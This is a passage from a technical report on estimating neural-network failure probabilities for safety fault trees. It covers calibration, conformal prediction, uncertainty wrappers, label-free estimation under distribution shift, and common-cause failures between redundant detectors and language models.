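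This gap between the test error and the method's estimate is suspicious, because the method assumes that the data are a random sample from the operational profile, and if so, the test error already estimates the same quantity. On a second artificial dataset, with sparser data, the test error is 8.0% and the estimate is 0.83%, almost ten times lower. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to networks being very robust on such simple data, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. A more likely reason is that the method takes the network's own majority answer as correct in cells that contain no data point, so a cell where the network is consistently wrong counts as free of errors. Their third dataset is dense, which leaves fewer such cells in the important regions, and its test error and estimate are much closer, at 0.79% and 0.52%.

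Zhao and colleagues state that this rule assumes the network does better than random guessing in every cell. They acknowledge that the assumption fails where the network performs very badly, and those regions matter most in a fault tree. The 97.5% upper bound in the main example is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%, so it leaves out the risk of wrongly labelled cells. The method also assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each cell and that the estimates of error and frequency are independent.

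Images make the number of cells unmanageable. A picture in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, and cutting the range of each in half gives more than 10⁹⁰⁰ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each picture into 16 numbers, divide that smaller space, and test only the 23,000 most frequent cells. At 6.74 seconds per cell, this takes about 43 hours. They suggest choosing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of the profile and assuming an error of 1 in the rest. That adds one percentage point to the estimate, fifty times Pai's target of 2 in 10,000 per runway sign.

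For CIFAR-10 the estimate is 23.4%, against a test error of 8.5%. The estimate is higher because the method randomly changes the pixels of each picture, and the network often misclassifies the altered pictures. Whether the higher figure is closer to the true failure probability depends on whether a real camera produces similar changes. Changes in lighting, for example, do not alter pixels at random.

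Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method and connect it to fault trees. They draw a random sample of cells, weight the results by frequency, and calculate an upper bound from the spread among the sampled cells. This adds the assumption that the sampling of cells is the main source of uncertainty. One of their cases is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. The top event in its fault tree is the vehicle coming too close to what it is inspecting, and one of the basic events is a misclassified object. The tree gives a tolerable probability for that basic event, which can be compared with the cell method's estimate. The estimate covers only the object's class, and Dong and colleagues leave errors in its position, late detections and tracking for later work.

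Their results also show how far this estimate can differ from test error. They trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another on pictures altered to fool it (adversarial training). The test error was 8.5% for the normal network and 16.3% for the adversarially trained one, yet the cell method gave the adversarially trained network the lower failure probability. If field pictures resemble the test pictures, an analyst who relied on the cell method would choose the network that fails more often.

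For a camera, error rates measured under a few named conditions are a better basis for a basic event than cells in a compressed space of 16 numbers. An engineer can check whether the truck works at night but has no way to check how often a cell occurs.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

Some differences between test and field have no name, so an analyst cannot condition on them. One example is the new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 mentioned in Section 4. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected them for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, so a network with a 24% error on the original ImageNet images would have an error of at least 35% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly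 harder.

In that study, the researchers were trying to reproduce the same conditions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) instead collected ten datasets in which the conditions differ, for example with test images from wildlife cameras in new places or from later years. Networks with standard training did substantially worse on the new conditions in all ten. An analyst can't reweight the old results in either case, because the old ImageNet images have no label showing which are slightly harder, and the old wildlife images show none of the new places.

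### Estimating field accuracy without labels

Field images are usually plentiful but labels are scarce, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the error rate from only the images and the network's outputs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes several such methods for radar, where the background echoes change with the surroundings and nobody can quickly confirm whether an echo came from a real target.

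The simplest way to estimate error in the field is to use the network's average confidence. A network usually gives each class a probability, and the highest one is its confidence in its answer. The estimated error is one minus the average confidence over the field inputs. This estimate is right only if the confidence matches the actual frequency of correct answers, which often stops being true when the inputs change.

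Average thresholded confidence chooses a confidence cut-off so that the share of labelled validation images below it equals the validation error. If the validation error is 2% and 2% of the validation images have a confidence below 0.7, the cut-off is 0.7. If 6% of the field images fall below 0.7, the estimated field error is 6%. The cut-off allows for a network that is generally overconfident, but the method still assumes that low confidence goes with errors in the field as it did in validation. If dust hides people in 3% of the field images and the network reports an empty aisle with a confidence of 0.99, the estimate will include none of those misses.

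Another method trains a second network on the same data and uses the rate at which the two disagree to estimate the error rate. This estimate leaves out every error that both networks make, and networks trained on the same data are likely to share many errors.

Zang and colleagues show that confidence-based estimates tend to understate error under shift, especially when the mix of classes the network predicts differs from the true mix. They instead estimate the error as the distance between the network's outputs on field data and the mix of classes in the training data. On measured radar data, this estimate was more accurate than the established methods at every degree of shift.

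By its definition, this method can overestimate or underestimate error. If 10% of the training cases and 20% of the field cases contain a target, it estimates a 10% error for a perfect detector. Suppose instead that a detector is fully confident on 1,000 field images, misses 50 targets and raises 50 false alarms. If the proportion of targets is the same in the field as in training, the detector also reports that proportion, because its misses and false alarms cancel out. The method then estimates zero error, although the detector is wrong on 10% of the images. Even an accurate estimate would give only the overall error, and the fault tree needs the miss rate.

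No method can avoid this problem without an assumption about what changed. Suppose 5% of the field images show a grey sheet on the ground, which the network ignores. The network is right if the sheets are shadows and wrong if they are steel plates, but the two may look identical from the camera's position. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves more generally that if the shift can take any form, more unlabelled field data give a better picture of the inputs but cannot reveal how the labels relate to them. Guarantees are possible under an assumption of covariate shift, label shift or some other stated link between test and field.

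Somebody therefore has to label some field data, though not necessarily much. If the truck's developers label 300 obstacles drawn at random from the field, they can expect about five misses if the miss rate is the test set's 1.7%, and 13 or 14 if it is 4.5%. A random field sample already weights conditions correctly, including conditions nobody thought to list. The labellers must also look at images in which the network found nothing, or they will never see the misses. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) shows how to combine such a sample with many unlabelled cases to estimate the true positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate, and the false positive rate more precisely. Some of its estimators also allow for covariate shift between the labelled and unlabelled cases.

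## Using a network's confidence scores as probabilities

Labelling a sample of field images takes people and time, whereas most classifiers already output a confidence score between 0 and 1 with every answer. If the truck's network classifies an aisle as clear with a confidence of 0.998, an analyst can enter 0.002 as the probability that it is wrong only if answers with that confidence are wrong in two of every thousand cases. The actual error rate is often much higher.

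### What a softmax score is

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the raw scores z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax score of class k = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

with the sum running over all classes. The network's answer is the class with the highest softmax score, and that score is its confidence. If "clear" has a raw score of 7 and "obstacle" has 0.8, the confidence in "clear" is 0.998.

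The softmax function guarantees only that a network's confidence scores are positive and add up to 1. The scores need not give the failure probability for this aisle in this light, even though they change with each image and the test error does not. If further training doubled every raw score, the network would give the same answers and make the same mistakes, but its confidence on this image would rise from 0.998 to 0.999996, and the implied failure probability would fall by a factor of about 500.

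Even an accurate confidence score does not give the miss rate that event A in the truck's fault tree requires. One minus the confidence in "clear" is the probability that an obstacle is present after an all-clear, like one minus the negative predictive value in the Dublin example. Suppose the network reports 9,500 of 10,000 images as clear, with an accurate average confidence of 99.9%. About 9.5 of those images then contain an obstacle. If 500 of the 10,000 images contain an obstacle, the miss rate is 9.5/500, or 1.9%, which is 19 times the 0.1% obtained by subtracting the confidence from one.

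### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p

If a network's confidence scores can be used as probabilities, about 80 of every 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. For such a network, the average of one minus confidence equals the error rate. Suppose it gives 600 answers with a confidence of 0.99 and 400 with a confidence of 0.9. It makes 6 errors in the first group and 40 in the second, an error rate of 4.6%, and the average of one minus confidence is also 4.6%.

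Checking whether confidence scores are calibrated requires labelled data, and the same data already gives the network's error rate. Calibrated scores therefore add nothing to the test error when a fault tree needs only a single overall failure probability. They are useful for identifying inputs on which the network is more likely to be wrong.

To check calibration, analysts sort the test cases into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated network follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

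ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m, n is the total, and the sum runs over the bins, usually 15.

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their time were badly calibrated. A 110-layer network had a test error of 27.8% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%. If it was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence implied an error of about 11%. A much older five-layer design misclassified 44.9% of the pictures but had an ECE of 4.9%, so calibration and accuracy are separate properties.

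Guo and colleagues linked inaccurate confidence scores to larger networks and weaker limits on the size of their weights, but did not claim to have proved the cause. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one of their training runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities became less accurate.

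### What a small calibration error can hide

Suppose a network is wrong on 300 of 10,000 labelled inputs, a test error of 3%. The system accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 and hands the rest to a person.

| | Inputs | Errors | Error rate | Average confidence | Errors implied by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,500 | 85 | 1.0% | 99.8% | 17 |
| Handed over | 1,500 | 215 | 14.3% | 85.7% | 215 |

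The accepted answers are wrong five times as often as their confidence implies, yet the ECE looks excellent. With the two groups as bins, it is 0.85 × 0.008, or about 0.7%, because the handed-over group contributes nothing. Guo and colleagues tested 19 combinations of network and dataset, and 15 had a higher ECE even after correction with their preferred method.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures gaps in percentage points, but in a fault tree the ratio matters. A gap of 0.8 points barely changes an error rate of 14% but can make one of 0.2% five times as large. The bins add to the problem. With 15 bins of equal width, the top one covers confidence scores from 0.933 to 1, so it mixes answers that imply a failure probability of 0.06 with answers that imply 0.0001.

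A small average can also hide a badly calibrated bin. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, one of Guo and colleagues' networks had a test error of 1.98% and an ECE of 0.44%, but in its worst bin, confidence and accuracy differed by 19 points. That bin can hold at most 2.3% of the images, or the ECE would be higher. The worst-bin figure depends heavily on how the bins are drawn, as Guo and colleagues warn, and so does the ECE. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) calls the fixed-bin ECE potentially "substantially biased" and uses other measures first. One of these is the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. It needs no bins, but *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) notes that it is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events, which matter most in a fault tree.

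A network's confidence can be far too high on a rare class without raising the ECE. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 1,000 images, 50 of which show a crouching person. It is right on 20 of those 50 and on 930 of the other 950. That is 950 out of 1,000, so the bin is perfectly calibrated. But the network is wrong on 60% of the images of crouching people, compared with the 5% that its confidence implies.

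Good calibration also doesn't show that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a network can be calibrated while giving the same confidence to every input. A network that is right 97% of the time and always reports 0.97 has an expected calibration error of zero, but no threshold on its confidence can pick out the errors.

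An analyst who wants to rely on answers with a confidence score of 0.9999 has to count the errors among such answers. By the rule of three, showing that they are wrong at most once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 such answers without an error. Confidence scores therefore do not reduce the amount of testing needed to establish small failure probabilities.

### The basic event when a person takes the doubtful cases

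In the example, the system produces a wrong result either when it accepts a wrong answer or when the person makes a mistake on a case it hands over:

```
System gives a wrong result
└── OR
    ├── Network wrong and answer accepted     85 of 10,000      0.0085
    └── AND
        ├── System hands the case over        1,500 of 10,000   0.15
        └── Person gets the case wrong        to be measured
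```

The first basic event is "wrong and accepted", with a probability of 0.0085 per input. Entering 0.002 from the average confidence would make this probability about four times too small. The 1.0% error rate among accepted answers is a conditional probability, so it has to go under an AND gate with "answer accepted", which has a probability of 0.85. The full test error of 3% would count all 215 errors on handed-over cases as failures, although the system never uses those answers.

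Cases handed over to a person need their own event because their risk depends on that person's error rate. If the person gets 4% of them wrong, that branch contributes 0.006. The two branches are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to 0.0145, about half the test error. The 4% must be measured on cases the system hands over, since they are probably harder than average.

Raising the threshold lowers the probability of "wrong and accepted" and increases the number of handovers. This trade-off depends only on how the confidence score ranks the inputs, so a badly calibrated score can still be useful. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores for spotting unreliable answers. Simple scores based on the softmax output were best at detecting misclassified images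 of the kind the network was trained on. For unfamiliar images, the best score varied with the network and with how unfamiliar the images were.

The developers should choose the threshold on validation data. Picking the best of many thresholds on the test set tends to make the error count too low, as does picking the best of twenty versions.

Many object detectors score only the objects they report, so an obstacle they miss has no score and never reaches the person at any threshold. Every such miss belongs in "wrong and accepted". A truck at full speed has no time to hand over to a person, so it slows down or stops instead. The second branch then needs an event for failing to stop in time, and needless stops belong in a different tree.

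### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for a badly calibrated network is temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax step. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. Developers keep the network fixed and choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels in a validation set.

Guo and colleagues found this surprisingly effective. On CIFAR-100, it cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. It also did better than methods with many more parameters, and some of those methods overfit the small validation set.

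The method does not change the test error, because dividing every score by the same number does not change which score is highest. In a network with two classes, it also preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence. With a T of 1.35, a confidence of 0.998 becomes 0.990 and 0.9 becomes 0.836. If the threshold also moves to 0.836, the system accepts the same 8,500 answers, including the same 85 errors, so the probability of "wrong and accepted" stays at 0.85%. If the threshold stays at 0.9, the system hands over more cases, and the analyst has to recount the accepted answers and errors.

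Temperature scaling usually makes confidence agree with accuracy on average for inputs like those in the validation set, but this isn't guaranteed for any finite set of data. It has only one adjustable number, so it can't correct overconfidence about crouching people without changing the confidence on everything else. On SVHN it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.44% to 0.17% but left a gap of 18 points between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin.

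### Confidence when conditions change

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether networks stay calibrated when their inputs change. They distorted the CIFAR-10 test pictures with 16 effects, such as blur, at five strengths each, which gave 80 altered test sets. The table shows how the ECE varied across these sets for an uncorrected network, the same kind of network with temperature scaling, and an ensemble that averages the outputs of ten separately trained networks.

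| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling was the best of the three under mild distortion, but on a quarter of the altered sets, confidence and accuracy still differed by 18 points or more. The ensemble did better. On a different task, predicting ad clicks, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

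Some newer networks are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports this for three recent designs on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%, so one minus confidence would have given an error rate of about 23% instead of 14%. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.016.

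When Hekler and colleagues distorted the images, the ECE of the recent networks fell, because distortion lowers accuracy more than confidence and so partly cancelled the networks' underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence, so for EVA, another recent design, the ECE under the strongest distortion was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. An analyst who saw only the low ECE on distorted images might wrongly conclude that the network's confidence tracks its accuracy, when two opposite errors had partly cancelled. The recent designs' advantage also depended on the data. After Hekler and colleagues adapted networks to photographs of skin lesions, the ECE again rose with the error rate, even for them.

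Artificial distortions may be a poor guide to real changes, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks with real changes in conditions, such as a different mammography machine or another laboratory's way of staining tissue. The best correction for single networks was fitted to ordinary images plus about a tenth as many unrelated photographs of textures. Adding the photographs improved calibration under the new conditions but often worsened it under the original ones. It probably works by lowering confidence in general, which is a sensible precaution but does not measure the error rate in the new conditions. Ensembles helped whichever correction was used, although adding the texture photographs often made their calibration worse.

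Lehmann and colleagues report the most discouraging results for handover systems. They took 16 pretrained networks, trained a final layer for each on satellite and aerial images, and added simulated cloud at five levels. On clear images, the average accuracy was 84% and the ECE was below 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest. At the middle level, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.400, and temperature scaling fitted on 400 clear images per dataset did not reduce it (0.403).

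Lehmann and colleagues also removed the least confident 10% of answers, as a handover system would, and measured the accuracy of the rest. On heavily clouded images, accuracy barely improved, so a person who took over the doubtful cases would have caught hardly more errors than one who took over cases at random. A developer also could not have picked a safe network in advance, because a network's calibration rank on clear images had almost no relation to its rank under cloud. Replacing the final layer with a different statistical model roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

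The clouds were simulated, and training the whole network instead of only its last layer might give different results. Still, an analyst can't apply the probability of "wrong and accepted" from a clean test to cloudy images, or to a truck with a dusty lens. The analyst has to count accepted cases and accepted errors again in each condition before weighting the conditions by frequency.

### Uncertainty wrappers

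Michael Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, proposed the uncertainty wrapper, a separate program that uses the circumstances in which a network gave an answer to estimate how likely that answer is to be wrong. The wrapper does not need the network's own confidence score or access to its internals, so it works with any network design.

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes a two-part method for estimating a network's uncertainty. The quality impact model covers things that make an input harder, such as poor light. It is a decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. The developers count the network's errors on labelled cases in each group and calculate an upper limit on the group's error rate at a chosen confidence level. The scope compliance model estimates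 the probability that the network is operating outside the conditions it was made for.

For the truck, one group might be "daylight, clean lens", with no misses in 600 obstacles, and another "dusk, dusty lens", with 12 misses in 300. The 95% upper limits on the miss rates are 0.5% and about 6.4%. If the truck slows down whenever the limit is above 1%, and 80% of its obstacles fall in the first group, the probability that it meets an obstacle at full speed and misses it is at most 0.8 × 0.005, or 0.4%, with 95% confidence.

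*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) defines uncertainty as the probability of a specific failure mode. This suits a fault tree much better than softmax confidence does, because developers can count only missed obstacles as failures. The paper also extends uncertainty wrappers to systems that combine several measurements over time. For Pai's runway signs, such a wrapper would estimate the uncertainty of the combined result from twelve images. An analyst could not get this estimate by multiplying the twelve separate uncertainties as if the images were independent.

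Each group's limit has the same guarantee as a limit on any counted error rate, under the same condition that the cases are independent and representative. The guarantee covers the group's average, not each image, so crouching people can still have a much higher miss rate than the rest of the "daylight, clean lens" group. With 20 groups and 95% limits, an average of one limit may be too low.

Another drawback of sorting inputs into groups is that two nearly identical images on either side of a brightness cut-off can get very different limits. The 2022 study looks for ways to soften these jumps. It also mentions a comparison with ensembles in which Jöckel and Kläs, who helped to develop the wrapper, found the wrapper especially useful when training data are limited. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies it to flow cytometry, a laboratory technique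 for analysing cells, so that users can judge which of a network's results to rely on.

A wrapper depends on knowing the current conditions. Herd and colleagues keep a separate failure count for each combination of conditions, and when the conditions are uncertain they split each observation between the counts. If the system estimates a 70% probability of rain, a failure adds 0.7 to the count for rain and 0.3 to the count for dry weather.

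The counts used to calculate the limits are a better source for the basic event's probability than the limits themselves. The frequency-weighted average of the limits is 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.064, or 1.7%, while the observed miss rate is 0.8%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes a network answer with a set of classes instead of one, and it controls how often the correct class is missing from the set. A common version works as follows:

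1. Take n labelled cases that played no part in training. For each one, calculate one minus the softmax score of the correct class.
2. Sort these values and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated failure rate. With 999 cases and α = 0.1, this is the 900th smallest.
3. For a new input, include every class for which one minus the softmax score is no higher than this value.

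The set then contains the correct class with a probability of at least 1 − α, however badly calibrated the network is. This requires only that the labelled cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

If a system accepts only prediction sets that contain a single class and hands over the rest, every accepted error is a case in which the set omits the correct class. The probability that an answer is both wrong and accepted is therefore at most α. The error rate among accepted answers can be higher. If α = 0.1 and 80% of inputs get single-class sets, it can reach 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%.

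The guarantee is also an average over all classes. If 5% of images contain an obstacle, a system could leave "obstacle" out of the set for all of them and still include the correct class for 95% of images. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee doesn't apply to individual classes, and that it fails overall when the mix of diseases changes. If the new mix is known, for example from patient records, the paper recommends resampling or weighting the labelled cases to match it.

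The truck's developers could instead run the three steps on obstacle images alone, which would limit the miss rate itself to α. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need at least 9,999 obstacle images. With exactly that many, the system would have to report an obstacle whenever the obstacle score was at least as high as the lowest score among them. One badly lit pallet with a very low score could then make the truck stop in nearly every aisle. The guarantee also averages over all the labelled sets the developers might have drawn, so a particular set may give a miss rate above α. They would still need the larger test to set a 95% limit on one fixed system.

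The guarantee fails when conditions change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested programs that predict the risk of chronic kidney disease, aiming for sets of answers that include the correct one for 90% of patients. The sets did so for 97% of patients in data like those used for calibration, but for only 22% to 25% of patients from a different database. For every patient in that second group, one program gave a set with a single answer, which indicates the least possible uncertainty, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

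The kidney study recommends tracking this share and treating a drop as a warning that the system has left its valid range. But an operator can see the drop only after learning the patients' true diagnoses, which would also give the error rate directly.

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, try to avoid the need for field labels by calibrating on the network's own answers to field inputs. Their lower bound on the share of prediction sets that contain the correct class depends on how well the network did on the original data and how far the inputs within each class have shifted. In their experiments, the method recovered part of the lost reliability but produced larger sets. The analyst has to justify the assumed limit on the shift within each class, which for a truck whose lens gathers dust means labelling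 some dusty images.

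## Combining the probability with other events in the tree

A network that misses one obstacle in 25 can meet a strict railway safety limit on paper if the fault tree combines it with enough other detectors under an AND gate. The 2023 tree by Gleirscher and colleagues for a driverless freight train shows how large this effect is and how much it depends on the assumption that the detectors fail independently.

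### Six detectors on a freight train

The top event is that the train's obstacle detection reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. Gleirscher and colleagues set the limit at 1 in 10 million per hour. They conclude from published results that no image-based detector of the time missed fewer than 2% of obstacles, and they use 4% in their example.

The train carries three pairs of detectors. In each pair, one channel is a neural network and the other is conventional image-processing software, and each has its own camera, processor and power supply. A pair reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes as soon as the pairs disagree, so it hits an undetected obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

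| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One channel misses | | 0.04 per obstacle |
| Both channels of a pair miss | 0.04² | 0.0016 per obstacle |
| All three pairs miss | 0.0016³ | 4.1 in a billion per obstacle |
| Obstacle or degraded input (such as fog) twice a day | × 2/24 | 3.4 in 10 billion per hour |

The result is about 290 times lower than the limit, so the measured miss rate hardly affects whether the limit is met. Even if each channel missed 10% of obstacles, the rate would be 8.3 in 100 million per hour, which is still within the limit.

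The paper gives the rate for a single pair as 6 in 100,000 per hour, but its formula, 2/24 × 0.0016, gives 13 in 100,000. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) print the correct figure in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a longer report from the same group. The error doesn't affect the final result, which uses the 0.0016 directly.

### Testing for unknown obstacles and for independence

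Gleirscher and colleagues propose two statistical tests to support the calculation. One searches for families of obstacle images that the network never recognises. To limit the probability of an unknown family, they imagine one more family that makes up a share p of all obstacles and that the network always misses. They calculate how many images they must draw to see every family, including the imagined one, with high confidence. If they draw that many without finding such a family, they conclude with the same confidence that it does not exist. Peleska and colleagues then add p to the miss rate measured on the known families, so that the total is a conservative estimate.

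Gleirscher and colleagues offer this as an alternative to counting misses, which takes too many images when the miss rate is very small, but their test needs at least as many. By the rule of three, ruling out a family that makes up 1 in 10,000 obstacles takes about 30,000 images. The known families also have to appear, which can only raise the number.

The other test checks whether the two channels of a pair are independent. For each test image, an algorithm marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A chi-square test then checks whether the two sets of marked pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. Otherwise, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the two channels miss obstacles independently and multiply the channels' miss rates.

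Two channels that rely on different pixels don't necessarily fail independently, because both can still miss a dark tree trunk at dusk. Conversely, two excellent channels would both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test would find a dependence between them even if neither ever missed anything. The test may also find no association because it used too few images.

Counting joint misses directly tests whether channels miss independently. On 10,000 images with obstacles, two independent channels that each miss 4% should both miss the obstacle in about 16. If a tenth of each channel's misses came from a shared cause, both would miss it in about 53, a difference that is easy to detect. But for all six channels together, the safety limit is about 1.2 joint misses per million obstacles. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets this limit takes about 2.5 million independent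 obstacles without a joint miss.

Gleirscher and colleagues do accept one common cause, bad weather. They expect at least one channel to recognise fog or a sandstorm and stop the train, because the images lose all discernible shapes or turn into noise. This is plausible for dense fog, but thin fog or low sun may hide an obstacle while the rest of the image looks normal.

They also note that EN 50129, the European railway standard, accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults. They therefore turn to ANSI/UL 4600, a newer American standard for autonomous systems, which lets an analyst include failures due to imperfect machine learning.

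### The beta factor

A common cause is one condition that makes several components fail together. Engineers usually describe its size with the beta factor, introduced by Fleming. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. The model splits each component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part due to events that fail the whole group:

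λ = λ(independent) + λ(common cause), and β = λ(common cause) / λ

The same split works for probabilities per demand. If 10% of the misses on the train come from causes that all six channels share, β is 0.1 and the AND gate needs a neighbour:

```
All six channels miss the obstacle
└── OR
    ├── A shared cause defeats all six       0.004
    └── AND
        └── Each channel misses on its own   0.036 each, six times
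```

The AND branch contributes about 2 in a billion, so the shared cause accounts for almost all of the result. At two obstacles or degraded inputs a day, the rate is 0.004 × 2/24, or 3.3 in 10,000 per hour. That is about a million times the published figure and 3,300 times the limit. It is also higher than the rate for a single pair of independent channels. Adding a seventh or eighth channel with the same weakness would not reduce it.

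To meet the limit, β could be at most 0.0000001 / (0.04 × 2/24), or about 3 in 100,000. This means that at most one in about 33,000 misses by one channel could have a cause that also makes the other five miss. A channel that misses 4% of obstacles has to encounter more than 800,000 of them to miss 33,000.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail. A low sun might blind only four of the six cameras, in which case the train would still stop. The beta factor can therefore be too pessimistic for large groups. It also doesn't show the analyst what to fix.

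It is better to model a known shared cause as its own event in the tree. In the warehouse example, both the network and the laser scanner often miss glass obstacles, and the joint miss probability was 13 times the product of the overall miss rates. The beta model would give the same result if about 24% of the scanner's misses came from shared causes, but modelling glass as its own event also makes it clear that glass is what to remove. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) goes further and represents shared influences in a Bayesian network, where several components can depend on the same condition. When the known causes are modelled explicitly, the beta factor only has to cover shared causes that nobody has identified.

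### How often different networks err together

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks. They hoped that programs written separately for the same task would have unrelated faults. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson which showed that such programs can fail on the same inputs.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, ran a similar experiment with image classifiers. If two networks have the same error rate p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

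P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

For a pair of networks with small p, the correlation ρ between their failures plays almost the same role as the common-cause factor β. Pairs of networks were trained on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10 images. Each network learned from half of the training data, and the two in a pair had either the same half or different halves.

| Difference between the two networks | Letters: correlation | Letters: accuracy | CIFAR-10: correlation | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
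|---|---|---|---|---|
| None but chance | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Architecture and starting weights | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Training data | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Changing the architecture made no difference. Using different training data helped but reduced accuracy somewhat, and the errors were still far from independent. On the train, a correlation of 0.58 would give a pair of channels a joint miss rate of 0.024 instead of 0.0016. The second channel would then catch about 40% of the first one's misses, instead of the 96% assumed in the tree.

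Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to make different mistakes. They could reduce the correlation to zero, but the individual networks got worse. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, to imitate different sensors, lowered the correlation more efficiently, though not enough for the product formula to hold. These were small networks on easy academic tasks, and the correlation between a camera and a radar could well be lower, but nobody should assume it is zero.

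Measuring the correlation between failures also takes a lot of data. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly proving better-than-human camera perception in a car would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent subsystems would cut this to about 52 million, because each would only have to reach the square root of the tolerable failure probability. But a correlation of just 0.01 raises the number to 37 billion. To justify using the 52 million figure, developers must first show that the correlation is no larger than the error rate of a single subsystem, which takes about as many frames as the direct test.

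More recently, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Combining two accurate models under an AND gate may therefore reduce the probability of failure less than their error rates suggest.

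An AND gate, however, needs the probability that both models are wrong, and this measure only covers questions where they already are. The benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer, since it found that all 15 models were wrong on the same 1.6% of questions. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about 76% of the time to produce that overlap. Yet a majority vote among them was right on 84.3% of questions, so typical error rates must have been much lower. The best single model did better than the vote, at 90.5%.

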